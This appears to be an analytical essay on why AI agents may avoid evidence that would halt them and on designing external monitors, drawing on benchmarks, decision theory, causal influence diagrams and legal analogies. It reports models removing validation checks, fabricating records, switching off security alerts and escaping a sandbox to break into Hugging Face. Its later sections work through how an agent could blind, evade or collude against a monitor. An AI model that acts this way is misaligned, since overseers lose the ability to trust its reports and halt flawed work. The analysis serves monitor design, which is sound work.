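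These results therefore support only the claim that the threat of a halt can deter some models from looking at free evidence. Similar threats had no effect on some models and made others look more, so the results do not show that language models have a general motive for ignorance.

The models' own explanations do not settle whether the models avoid evidence that could stop them. Tafveez used Gemini 3.6 Flash to classify the explanations, and it found none that presented not knowing as an advantage. But the explanations often left out things that had changed the models' choices. In one set of borderline cases, Tafveez replaced a description of miscellaneous records with one of a named report that might exist. This led the models to inspect in 48 to 80 percent of the cases they had skipped, depending on the model, but only 20 to 68 percent of the explanations mentioned the new description.

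SAFE is a single preprint that nobody appears to have replicated. It covers four models from two companies, and both companies have since released newer ones. Tafveez also chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had looked less often in them before, so o3's 40 percent does not estimate how often it would look in general. Every prompt also told the model that it could look and described the downside of looking, whereas an agent working on a real release would have to think of running a test without being prompted.

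### Evidence that agents overlook

Agents often fail to use evidence even when it would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would find them, for example in a file called solution.sh in the working directory. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the file in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 percent. In 97.5 percent of runs on AppWorld, which has everyday tasks such as managing email, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of a command that would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 percent of runs.

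An agent might have left the solution unused because it suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues used another model to review the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution and did not use it. The review found no case of an agent rejecting the solution as a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9 percent of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In more than 96 percent of these runs on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, the reasoning did not mention the solution.

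Simple changes made the agents more attentive. When gpt-oss-120b first saw the file, the researchers sent it a message asking it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant. This raised its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 37 to 53 percent. A larger reasoning budget also raised its use of the file, from 11 percent at the lowest setting to 37 percent at the highest. These agents had nothing to lose by reading the solution, so inattention best explains their failure to use it. An agent that ignores a sign of a flaw may be inattentive too.

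The agents in that study ran on models that are now well behind the best, but newer ones also investigate too little. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models on tasks such as issuing refunds. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only had to say whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, they were right in at least 94 percent of cases. In another 175 cases, the agent had to investigate, establish why it should not act, and then take no action. The two models succeeded in 59 to 66 percent of these, depending on the software that connected them to their tools.

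One common failure was stopping before finishing the investigation. This can't be a way of avoiding a halt, since the agent stops anyway. Acting too early was also common, but it is harder to interpret because the agent could be either hasty or avoiding evidence that could stop it.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude-Haiku-5.5, on requests such as making a payment, and hid facts that determined whether the agent was permitted to carry them out, such as the authorisation limit. In some trials, the agent had an optional audit tool that returned all the hidden facts. Access to this tool reduced prohibited actions in all ten models, although some used it much less consistently than others. This counts against a general policy of avoiding such evidence, since an agent with that policy could have left the tool unused.

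### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Sometimes an agent finds the evidence and still does not stop. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in one respect that makes going ahead wrong. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent.

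None of the 17 models reached 60 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out, but correctly abstained on only 59.1 percent of the tasks they should not have. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at judging when to stop. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

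In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appeared only once the agent was using its tools, for example because a tool failed or two records disagreed. Liu and colleagues found that when agents failed to abstain on these tasks, they had already seen the reason in a tool's output 74 percent of the time. In one of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking material as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a $500 transfer was missing, but made the transfer anyway.

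Those agents already had the information they needed, so they had not avoided the evidence, and ordering them to run more tests would not have helped. In the other 26 percent of failures, the agent had not seen the reason to stop, and the result alone is not enough to tell whether it avoided looking or just searched too little.

Models in SAFE halted much more often after finding a problem than Liu and colleagues' agents did. When they inspected and found an issue that called for a halt, o3 halted in 88.0 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 93.8 percent and both Claude models in all of them. Much of the difference may come from how the problem was presented. The SAFE prompt stated the finding by itself and listed halting as one of three options, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents had to notice the problem among their tools' outputs and decide for themselves that it was a reason to stop.

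## What an external monitor must be independent of

An external monitor can stop the release whether the agent overlooks a flaw or notices it and carries on, because the monitor does not rely on the agent to recognise the problem. Whether it also removes the agent's reason to stay ignorant of flaws depends on what can influence the monitor's verdict.

### External to the agent's beliefs

A monitor is external if its own verdict triggers the halt, regardless of where it runs. A line of code that runs the release's test suite and stops the program if any test fails is an external monitor, even if it runs inside the agent's own process. But a line that looks up the agent's credence in a flaw and stops the program if it is above 0.5 still implements the old halt rule.

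A physically separate monitor can still depend on the agent. For example, a person in another building may hold the off switch but press it only when the agent reports a flaw. Her verdict then follows the agent's belief, and the agent can avoid a halt by having nothing to report.

The simplest external monitor is a tripwire, a preset condition that stops the system automatically. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the dangers of machines more capable than people, describes tripwires as mechanisms that run diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they find signs of dangerous activity. A tripwire is fast and predictable, but it catches only what its designers thought to test for. A human or a second model can respond to problems that nobody listed in advance. Each kind of monitor can be independent of the agent's knowledge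 or lose that independence, depending on what it takes in:

| Monitor | What triggers the halt | How the agent's knowledge could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | A preset condition | The condition refers to the agent's logs or internal activity |
| Human with an off switch | The person's judgement | The person relies on the agent's reports |
| Second model | The second model's verdict | Its input includes the agent's reasoning or test results |
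| Checker inside the agent's process | The result of a check on the release | The check uses the agent's stored conclusions |

Where the monitor runs still matters for security, since an agent can more easily tamper with a monitor that shares its process. But it does not determine whether the agent gains by staying ignorant.

### Why knowledge should not hurt the agent

The case for external monitors rests on three premises:

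1. Only the monitor's verdict triggers a halt.
2. For any given release, that verdict does not vary with what the agent knows.
3. Knowing something takes no option away from the agent.

If all three hold, the agent's options are restored, so Good's theorem applies again and free knowledge is worth at least zero to the agent. After the test, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without it, and doing so will lead to a halt exactly as often. It can therefore always match the score it would have had without the knowledge, and it may find something better to do.

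For any given release, the monitor's verdict must be independent of what the agent knows. Let R be a full description of the release, including any flaws, and let K be what the agent knows. The requirement is then P(halt | R, K) = P(halt | R). The agent's knowledge may still affect the verdict through its actions, since an agent that finds a bug can fix it and so change R.

A second model trained on much the same data as the agent may miss the same flaws. That makes it a worse detector but does not by itself give the agent a reason to stay ignorant of flaws in its plan, because testing the plan would not change what the second model notices.

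In the software example, suppose the designers drop the instruction to halt and install a monitor that catches 80 percent of flawed releases and raises no false alarms. The agent still scores 100 for shipping and 0 for halting, and the chance of a flaw is still 0.3. If the agent doesn't test, the monitor stops the release with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the agent's expected score is 76. If it tests, there is a 0.7 chance that it learns the release is sound and scores 100. Otherwise it learns of a flaw, submits the release anyway, and has a 20 percent chance of getting the release past the monitor. Its expected score is again 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

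The test was worth −30 under the halt rule and is now worth 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between running the test and skipping it, and would skip it if running it used up even one point.

This changes if the agent can fix the flaws it finds. Suppose a fix lowers the score by 10 points. Fixing a flaw then gives a score of 90, while gambling on the monitor gives 20 on average, so the agent will fix it. Testing now gives an average score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97, which makes the test worth 21 points. If a fix lowers the score by c points, the test is worth 0.3 × (80 − c) when c is below 80 and nothing otherwise.

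The monitor makes the repair worthwhile. Without a monitor or a halt rule, a flawed release scores 100, and the agent would lose 10 points by fixing it. With the monitor, the agent has a selfish reason to look for and correct its own mistakes, even though its objective still scores sound and flawed releases the same.

### A leftover halt rule and a duty to repair

If designers keep the old instruction as a backup, the agent halts when either the monitor objects or its own credence in a flaw exceeds 0.5. This breaks the premise that only the monitor can trigger a halt. If the agent doesn't test, it still expects 76 points. If it tests and no repair is possible, it has to halt whenever there is a flaw, so it expects 70. The agent therefore has an incentive not to test again, although it now gains 6 points by not testing instead of 30. The backup may still be worth having, because it helps with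 flaws that the agent discovers by accident.

The premise about options can fail even if the agent never has to halt. *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (Allenbach and Zeckhauser, 2026) gives the example of a landlord who may avoid testing an apartment for lead because a positive result would force her to remove it. An agent that must repair every flaw it knows about is in a similar position. If a repair loses the agent 10 points, the duty makes no difference, because the agent would make the repair anyway. If a repair loses it 90, the agent would rather take its 20 percent chance with the monitor, but the duty forbids that. Testing then yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, which is less than the 76 it expects without testing. The duty therefore deters inquiry only when it requires a repair the agent would otherwise not make.

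### When what the agent learns reaches the monitor

Leakage is any route by which information the agent learns reaches the monitor and changes the chance of a halt. It violates the assumption that the monitor's verdict does not depend on what the agent knows.

Suppose that flaws can't be repaired and that the monitor can read the agent's test logs, so it always catches a flaw the agent knows about. An agent that tests ships only sound releases and expects 70, but an agent that doesn't test still expects 76. Giving the monitor access to the logs therefore gives the agent a reason not to test, and so to produce less evidence for the monitor.

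More generally, let p be the chance of a flaw, d₀ the chance that the monitor catches a flaw unknown to the agent, and d₁ the chance that it catches a known one. If the agent cannot make repairs, and the monitor raises no false alarms, the value of the test is

−p(d₁ − d₀)(u − s)

where u is the utility of shipping and s the utility of halting. With d₀ = 0.8 and d₁ = 1, this gives −6. If the monitor could catch 95 percent of flaws without the logs, the agent would lose only 1.5 points by testing. If it could catch none without them, the loss would be 30, the same as under the original halt rule. A monitor that depends entirely on the agent's findings therefore recreates the original incentive, even though someone else presses the button.

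Leakage can also benefit the agent. Suppose the monitor wrongly stops 10 percent of sound releases, but lets a release through if the logs record that it passed the agent's test. Without the test, the agent expects 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69. With the test, every sound release ships and the agent expects 70. An agent that often faces false alarms may therefore have an incentive to share its information with the monitor.

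The fact that someone has taken a test can leak, as well as the result. In *Deliberate Ignorance*, the volume that contains their survey of models, Trimmer and colleagues point out that people may also have a reason to stay ignorant when others would find out that they had acquired the information. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) gives a worked example in which a government agency invites bids from a small company and a large one, and offers both a report from which they could tell which of two internet systems it needs. If both read the report, the small company invests in the right system, the large one responds with a low bid, and the small company gets a payoff of 1. If the small company visibly submits its bid without reading the report, it doesn't invest, both companies bid high, and the small company gets a payoff of 2.

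The gain comes entirely from the large company's reaction. Taneva and Wiseman note that if nobody could observe whether a bidder had read the report, reading it would never leave that bidder worse off. Similarly, testing a release can leave an agent worse off if the monitor reacts to the act of testing, since probing software for weaknesses can look a lot like attacking it. If a monitor stopped one in ten of the tested releases it would otherwise have let through, testing would lower the agent's expected score from 76 to 68.4, even if the result stayed private.

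### Strategic information asceticism

In *Strategic Information Asceticism*, Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) use the title phrase for this kind of ignorance. A decision-maker practises it when she deliberately declines valuable information, available at a worthwhile cost, because she fears that others might obtain it through monitoring, leaks or compulsory disclosure and use it against her. She must also strictly prefer to have the information if nobody else would react.

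Refusing a test for Huntington's disease because insurers might learn the result fits the definition, but refusing it to avoid painful news does not. Someone who fears the insurers has a reason to take the test if the clinic can guarantee confidentiality. Allenbach and Zeckhauser also cite Apple, which tightly limited outside market tests before launching the first iPhone, and OpenAI, which released ChatGPT suddenly instead of testing it more widely. In their view, both companies wanted to surprise competitors, and quality suffered as a result.

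Their mathematical example concerns a clean-energy start-up, firm A, that may bid for a city contract. A pilot project would give it a score s, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, for how attractive the market is. If the results are private, A can use them to stay out of a poor market. But if a public-records law lets a competitor see them, good results attract the competitor and drive the price down. With the payoffs in the example, this happens once s exceeds about 67. A expects 125 if it bids without a pilot, 128 with a private pilot, and 112 with a pilot that its competitor can see. Allenbach and Zeckhauser calculate that A should run the pilot only if it thinks there is at least a 77 percent chance of keeping the results private. (The rounded payoffs given here would put the threshold at 81 percent.)

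The agent that expects 70 with a test and 76 without one is close to this case but does not quite fit the definition, because a private test would be worth 0 to it. It fits if the agent can repair some flaws. Suppose it can fix one flaw in ten, at a cost of 10 points, and cannot tell in advance whether a flaw will be one of these. A repaired release gets past the monitor. The agent's expected scores are then:

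| | Expected score |
|---|---|
| No test | 76 |
| A test whose result stays private | 78.1 |
| A test whose result reaches the monitor | 72.7 |

The agent would run the test if it were at least 61 percent confident that the result would stay private. If it expects the monitor to see the result, it skips the test and leaves the repairable flaws in place.

This example can also be used to measure how much leakage harms the designers. With a private test, the agent fixes a tenth of the flaws and the monitor misses a fifth of the rest, so 5.4 percent of all attempted releases ship with a flaw. If leakage deters the agent from testing, 6 percent do. The difference is small because so few flaws can be repaired. If more than about 22 percent were repairable, the agent would test even when the monitor could see the results. In this model, leakage harms the designers only if it deters a test that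 would have led to a repair.

That conclusion assumes that the monitor judges the release in its final state. If the monitor halts whenever a flaw appears in the logs, even one the agent has since fixed, the agent gains nothing from the repair and the value of testing returns to −6.

### How the law treats people who did not look

Courts face a similar choice about what should trigger a penalty. Allenbach and Zeckhauser sort legal rules into four groups by how much a person's knowledge matters.

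Under a rule of actual knowledge, a person is liable only if the state can prove that they knew. This gives people the same reason to stay ignorant that a belief-contingent instruction gives an agent. American courts have sometimes excused taxpayers for not reporting foreign accounts or income because they did not know they had to. Strict liability makes knowledge irrelevant, so a landowner may have to clean up hazardous waste whether or not they knew it was there. Similarly, an external monitor without leakage stops a flawed release regardless of what the agent knew.

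The other two rules penalise people for failing to look. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have known. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because they had not equipped their boats with radios that could have received weather warnings. Willful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid confirming something they strongly suspect. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), where a company had avoided checking whether a rival held a patent.

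A designer can borrow the idea behind negligence by having the monitor stop every release that has no test log. The agent then scores 0 if it doesn't test and 70 if it does, even if the monitor reads every result. This reverses the agent's incentive without making its findings private.

But the rule works only for tests that designers know to demand, and an agent that can choose among tests will still prefer one unlikely to find anything. A monitor that tried to punish willful blindness would have the harder task of establishing what the agent suspected and why it did not investigate. Human courts have trouble with this too. Allenbach and Zeckhauser cite Jonathan Marcus's observation that many courts worry that juries will confuse a defendant who consciously avoided the truth with one who merely should have known it.

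### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this to learn what the agent has noticed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect its mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

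OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a study of models earlier than GPT-6 Astra, found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring its reasoning about them helped further. Developers can also run a smaller model with more reasoning effort, which gives about the same ability as a larger one and is easier to monitor. This uses more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

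Some monitors inspect a model's internal activity as well as its text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system whose detectors inspect this activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages human staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the flagged activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

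Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the expanded system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the system can detect a break-in of a known kind. The test doesn't measure how well the system would detect an ordinary flaw in a plan, or how an agent would behave if it expected to be monitored.

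Access to an agent's reasoning and internal activity can help a monitor catch flaws the agent knows about, but it can also give the agent a reason not to look for them. An agent that knows about a flaw can submit the same release, with the same message, as an agent that doesn't. A monitor that sees only the release and message can't tell the two agents apart, so knowing about the flaw doesn't put the release at risk. Reasoning is harder to disguise. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this difficulty as reassuring because it makes the reasoning more useful for oversight. But if an agent that wants to ship can't keep a known flaw out of its reasoning, it has a reason to avoid finding the flaw in the first place.

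Designers may well do better to have the monitor read the agent's reasoning anyway, because agents learn many things without setting out to. In the example where one flaw in ten is repairable, reading the reasoning deters the agent from testing, but also lets the monitor catch every flaw the agent comes across during its work. If the agent would come across more than one flaw in ten this way, fewer flawed releases ship when the monitor reads its reasoning. The case for this is weaker if the agent could fix many flaws but a clumsy monitor would halt it for finding them.

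In the longer term, training could also teach a model to stop mentioning flaws or to stop looking for them. An automated grader often sets the reward in reinforcement learning, and it could have this effect if it marked down reasoning that mentioned a flaw. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Reasoning that training does not directly reward or penalise may still reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

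OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines under which automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The reward then can't depend directly on whether the model wrote that it had found a flaw.

This separates the reasoning from the grader, but not from the monitor. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning during training and stops an attempt after the model notices a flaw. If the grader scores the unfinished attempt 0, the model's reward still depends on its reasoning, because the reasoning led to the halt. Training would then favour the release agent that doesn't test, which averages 76, over the one that does, which averages 70. Developers could avoid this by leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data, so that they don't affect the reward for testing.

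The strength of this pressure in practice is uncertain. OpenAI's monitorability study found that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. That is encouraging, but a model that is easy to monitor could still look for flaws less than it should. An experiment would have to measure separately how often a model looks for flaws and how openly it reasons about those it finds.

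### What the monitor misses

A monitor without access to what the agent knows will miss some flaws that the agent could have reported. In the original example, 300 of 1,000 attempted releases have a flaw, and the monitor stops 240 of those and lets 60 through. An agent that ran the accurate test every time and reported the results honestly would let none through.

If the monitor can run the agent's test itself, it should, and it would then catch all 300 without relying on the agent. But some tests depend on information that only the agent has, such as which approaches it tried and abandoned, or which requirement it guessed at because the documentation was unclear. A monitor that sees only the finished release may have no indication that there was anything to check. It could reconstruct some of this information from the code and its own tools, but that takes work. OpenAI estimates that its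 monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, even though the monitoring system can read their reasoning where it is available.

Designers can improve a monitor by giving it better tools for examining the release or by giving it the agent's findings, but the two affect the agent differently. Better tools make the monitor more likely to catch flaws whether or not the agent knows about them, and make repairs more attractive to the agent. Sharing the agent's findings helps the monitor catch only flaws that the agent has already found, so it may discourage the agent from looking for flaws. To get honest reports without discouraging this search, designers would have to make reporting a flaw worthwhile for the agent, for example by rewarding reports separately from the task.

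## The agent's reasons to blind or evade the monitor

An external monitor can remove the release agent's reason to stay ignorant, but it also gives the agent a reason to hide information from the monitor. Under the halt rule, the agent gained 30 points by staying ignorant. With a monitor that catches 80 percent of flawed releases, the agent expects 76 points and would gain another 24 if the monitor could detect nothing.

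*The Veto Variable* argues that a capable agent always has an incentive to weaken whatever makes oversight effective. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do to the monitor and how many points it loses by doing so.

### Where the agent can interfere

The agent's decision determines the release, the release determines the evidence the monitor receives, and the evidence determines the verdict. If the verdict is that the release is flawed, the monitor halts the agent, and the agent scores 0.

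Blinding means changing what the monitor receives so that it no longer shows what happened. This breaks the link between the release and the evidence, as when a flawed release appears sound in the monitor's record. In evasion, the agent leaves that link intact but chooses conduct that an intact monitor will not recognise as flawed. For example, given two equally flawed releases, it might pick the one whose flaw the monitor doesn't test for. The monitor then receives the whole release and still reaches the wrong verdict. In collusion, the monitor recognises the flaw but doesn't report it because it is acting together with the agent, which breaks the link between the evidence and the verdict.

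Blinding and evasion need different remedies. Designers can stop blinding by protecting the monitor's evidence from changes, but an agent can still evade a monitor whose evidence is accurate. A monitor that recognises more kinds of flaw is harder to evade, but it can't detect a flaw if no evidence of it reaches the monitor.

Models already sometimes interfere with checks. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in its models. The agents found that some models had removed validation checks blocking their progress, and others had fabricated records without telling the user. Because the agents were looking for bad behaviour, their findings do not show how common it is.

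An agent can also blind a monitor by mistake. In another case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. An analysis of incentives would not predict this, since the agent was apparently just interpreting its instructions too broadly.

### Causal influence diagrams

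A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that shows what an agent might want to influence. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. In its diagram, the recommendation is a decision node, because the program chooses it. The person's fitness is a utility node, because the program tries to maximise it. Everything else is a chance node, including the person's physical activity and the step count on their fitness tracker. Activity affects both the step count and fitness, so it has an arrow to each. The recommendation also has an arrow to fitness. A dotted arrow from the step count to the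 recommendation means that the program knows the step count when it decides. Activity has no dotted arrow to the recommendation, because the program cannot measure activity directly.

The diagram for the monitored release looks like this:

decision → release → evidence → verdict → halt → score

The score is the utility node, and the four nodes in the middle are chance nodes. If the agent can blind the monitor, an arrow also runs directly from the decision to the evidence. Another runs from the decision to the score, because repairs and blinding use up points.

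In a causal diagram, influence travels only in the direction of the arrows, but information can travel both ways. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground does not make it rain. So to find what an agent might want to influence, we follow the arrows forward from its decision.

### The instrumental control incentive

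An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this with a thought experiment. Imagine two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through a variable X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. In symbols, the condition is that for some alternative decision d,

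E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent has observed, and U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. This must hold for every policy that is optimal for the agent.

Suppose the release agent has found a flaw and can blind the monitor, which loses it 5 points. If it blinds the monitor, the release ships and the agent scores 95. Now suppose the agent still loses the 5 points, but the monitor's evidence X is what it would have been under decision d, submitting the release without blinding. The monitor then detects the flaw and lets the release through only 20 percent of the time, so the expected score is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. Since 15 differs from 95, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the evidence.

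Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that this calculation is often unnecessary. In a problem with a single decision, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one way of filling in the numbers.

If no directed path runs from the decision to X, the agent cannot change X. If none runs from X to the utility, changing X cannot change the utility. In both cases the first copy of the decision makes no difference, which proves half of the result. For the other half, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) constructs an example for any diagram with a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else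 to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. If X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would fall to 0.

Carey and colleagues also distinguish what an agent would like to control from what it can control. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but if it can't cause the resignation, it has no instrumental control incentive over it. Similarly, an agent that can't influence the monitor's evidence might benefit if the monitor were blind, but it would have no way to blind it.

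In the release diagram, every node from the release to the halt lies on a path from the decision to the score, so the diagram admits an incentive on all of them. But it doesn't show how strong these incentives are. The arrows would be the same if the agent had to give up 500 points instead of 5 to blind the monitor, although no agent that maximised its score would then do it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strengths of different incentives.

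A diagram can also leave out something the agent can do. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues mention a Super Mario game in which a player can run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A diagram based on the rules of the game would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score. Designers who draw no arrow from the agent to the monitor's evidence may be making the same mistake.

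The criterion is also less reliable if the monitor adapts to the agent. Everitt and colleagues explain in their series that the single-decision analysis can carry over to a setting with several agents if the others follow fixed policies, but that in practice they may change their behaviour. A tripwire fits the assumption of a fixed policy well, but a second model that learns from its mistakes may not.

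### Cutting the path

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to influence something by redesigning the system so that this influence no longer affects the agent's reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues discuss a program that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may gain by making the user more predictable. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would no longer affect its reward.

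In the release diagram, designers would make the corresponding cut after the verdict, by arranging the score so that the agent neither gains nor loses from a halt. Carey and colleagues caution that removing an incentive on one variable may achieve little if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose that here a halt makes no difference to the agent's score, but the agent gets points for keeping a short log. If the monitor reads the same log, the agent may delete entries that the monitor needs.

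Designers could also give the monitor only evidence that the agent can't affect. For example, before the agent starts work, a monitor could inspect the goal that the designers wrote. The agent can't interfere with this inspection, which may well reveal a flaw in the goal but can't reveal one in a plan that the agent hasn't made yet. To detect flaws in the agent's conduct, the monitor needs evidence that depends on that conduct, because otherwise it would reach the same verdict whatever the agent did.

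It may therefore be possible to remove the direct arrow from the decision to the evidence, which blinding uses, but the path through the release has to stay. Evasion and repair both use that path. Designers welcome repair, but the criterion does not distinguish it from evasion, because an agent that fixes a flaw to avoid a halt is also influencing the monitor's evidence as a means to its score.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse, is a question-answering system designed to avoid self-fulfilling answers, such as a prediction of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors. After each question, the designers toss a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer and give the system a reward of 0 whether or not it is right, so the system has no reason to use the answer to influence the world. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the reward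 depends on its accuracy, so the system has a reason to influence the world but no way to do so.

A monitor is harder to treat this way because it must be able to halt the agent on the releases it inspects. Fixing the agent's score on those releases would be another cut after the verdict. Leaving the other releases uninspected would let their flaws through, unless the designers could score those releases without shipping them.

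### What blinding is worth to the release agent

If designers leave the path in place, the agent's choice depends on the numbers. Suppose again that the agent can blind the monitor completely for 5 points, or repair a flaw for 10. Its main options are:

| What the agent does | Expected score | Flawed releases shipped per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Submits without testing | 76 | 60 |
| Blinds the monitor without testing | 95 | 300 |
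| Tests and repairs any flaw | 97 | 0 |
| Tests and blinds the monitor only if there is a flaw | 98.5 | 300 |

If the agent blinds the monitor without testing, every release ships, but the agent loses 5 points each time, so it scores 100 − 5 = 95. Testing and repairing still scores higher, at 97, because the agent loses points only when there is a flaw, even though it loses twice as many points for a repair as for blinding. But the agent can also test and then blind the monitor only when it finds a flaw, which scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 = 98.5. This is the agent's best option, and it leaves the designers with as many flawed releases as if they had no monitor.

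An agent that has found a flaw will either repair it or blind the monitor, whichever loses it fewer points, as long as that loss is below the 80 points it expects to lose by leaving the flaw for the monitor to find. Designers can therefore deter blinding without making it impossible, provided that it loses the agent more than the 10 points that repair does in this example. They can secure the monitor better, penalise tampering, or reduce the loss from repair, for instance by giving the agent more time to fix what it finds.

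Flaws that the agent cannot repair are more dangerous. Suppose no repair is possible and blinding the monitor lowers the agent's score by 30 points. An agent that hasn't tested the release would score 70 by blinding the monitor and 76 by leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone. An agent with a free and accurate test can blind the monitor only when a release is flawed, for an expected score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. It will therefore run the test, and the number of flawed releases that ship will rise from 60 to 300 per thousand, which leaves the designers much worse off.

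The designers may also have trouble noticing that the agent is blinding the monitor. The monitor raises no alarms whether the agent repairs every flaw or blinds the monitor whenever there is one. The designers therefore cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the agent ships no flawed releases or 300 in a thousand.

### A check the planner does not know about

Another approach is to let the agent's conduct still affect the monitor's evidence but hide this from the agent. An agent that plans as if there were no monitor has no reason to interfere with the monitor.

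Jeremy Gillen's January 2025 post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* takes its idea of withheld conditions from validation sets in machine learning. Developers train a model on part of their data and keep the rest back as a validation set. A model that has only picked up quirks of its training data will do badly on the validation set. A good score there is informative because training did not optimize for it.

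In Gillen's longer example, an AI system is asked to copy a strawberry exactly down to its cells but not its molecules. The designers tell the planner what the copy should look like to a camera, what its chemical composition should be and roughly how much effort to use. They withhold the number, types and positions of the cells, the ban on microscopic machines that copy themselves, and the requirement that quantities such as energy use stay the same outside the room.

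The check is much less informative if the planner knows about it. Gillen writes that a clever planner would treat the validation step as an obstacle and look for ways to overcome it. In the release example, if the agent submits without interfering, a pass from the monitor lowers the chance of a flaw from 30 percent to about 8 percent (0.06 / 0.76). If the agent can get every flawed release past the monitor, a pass leaves the chance at 30 percent.

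The planner could get past Gillen's check without blinding anything. If it guessed the withheld conditions, it could look for a plan that met them and still exploited a gap nobody had thought of. The designers want those conditions met, but once the planner aims at them, they become part of the goal and are no longer an independent test of it.

The designers can spoil the check themselves, even if the planner knows nothing about it. Gillen warns that they could easily rework the goal each time a plan fails until one passes, which amounts to training on the validation set. A commenter on the post suggests that a failure should have consequences for the institution, such as replacing whoever was in charge of the specification and starting again.

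Gillen's fact-conditional goal relies on a hypothetical planner that does not know about the check. He thinks designers can keep it unaware because simulating other agents is common. For example, a chess program predicts its opponent's moves without the simulated opponent realising it is simulated. Language models are harder to keep unaware, since they often notice that a situation is artificial.

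### Whether designers can keep a monitor secret

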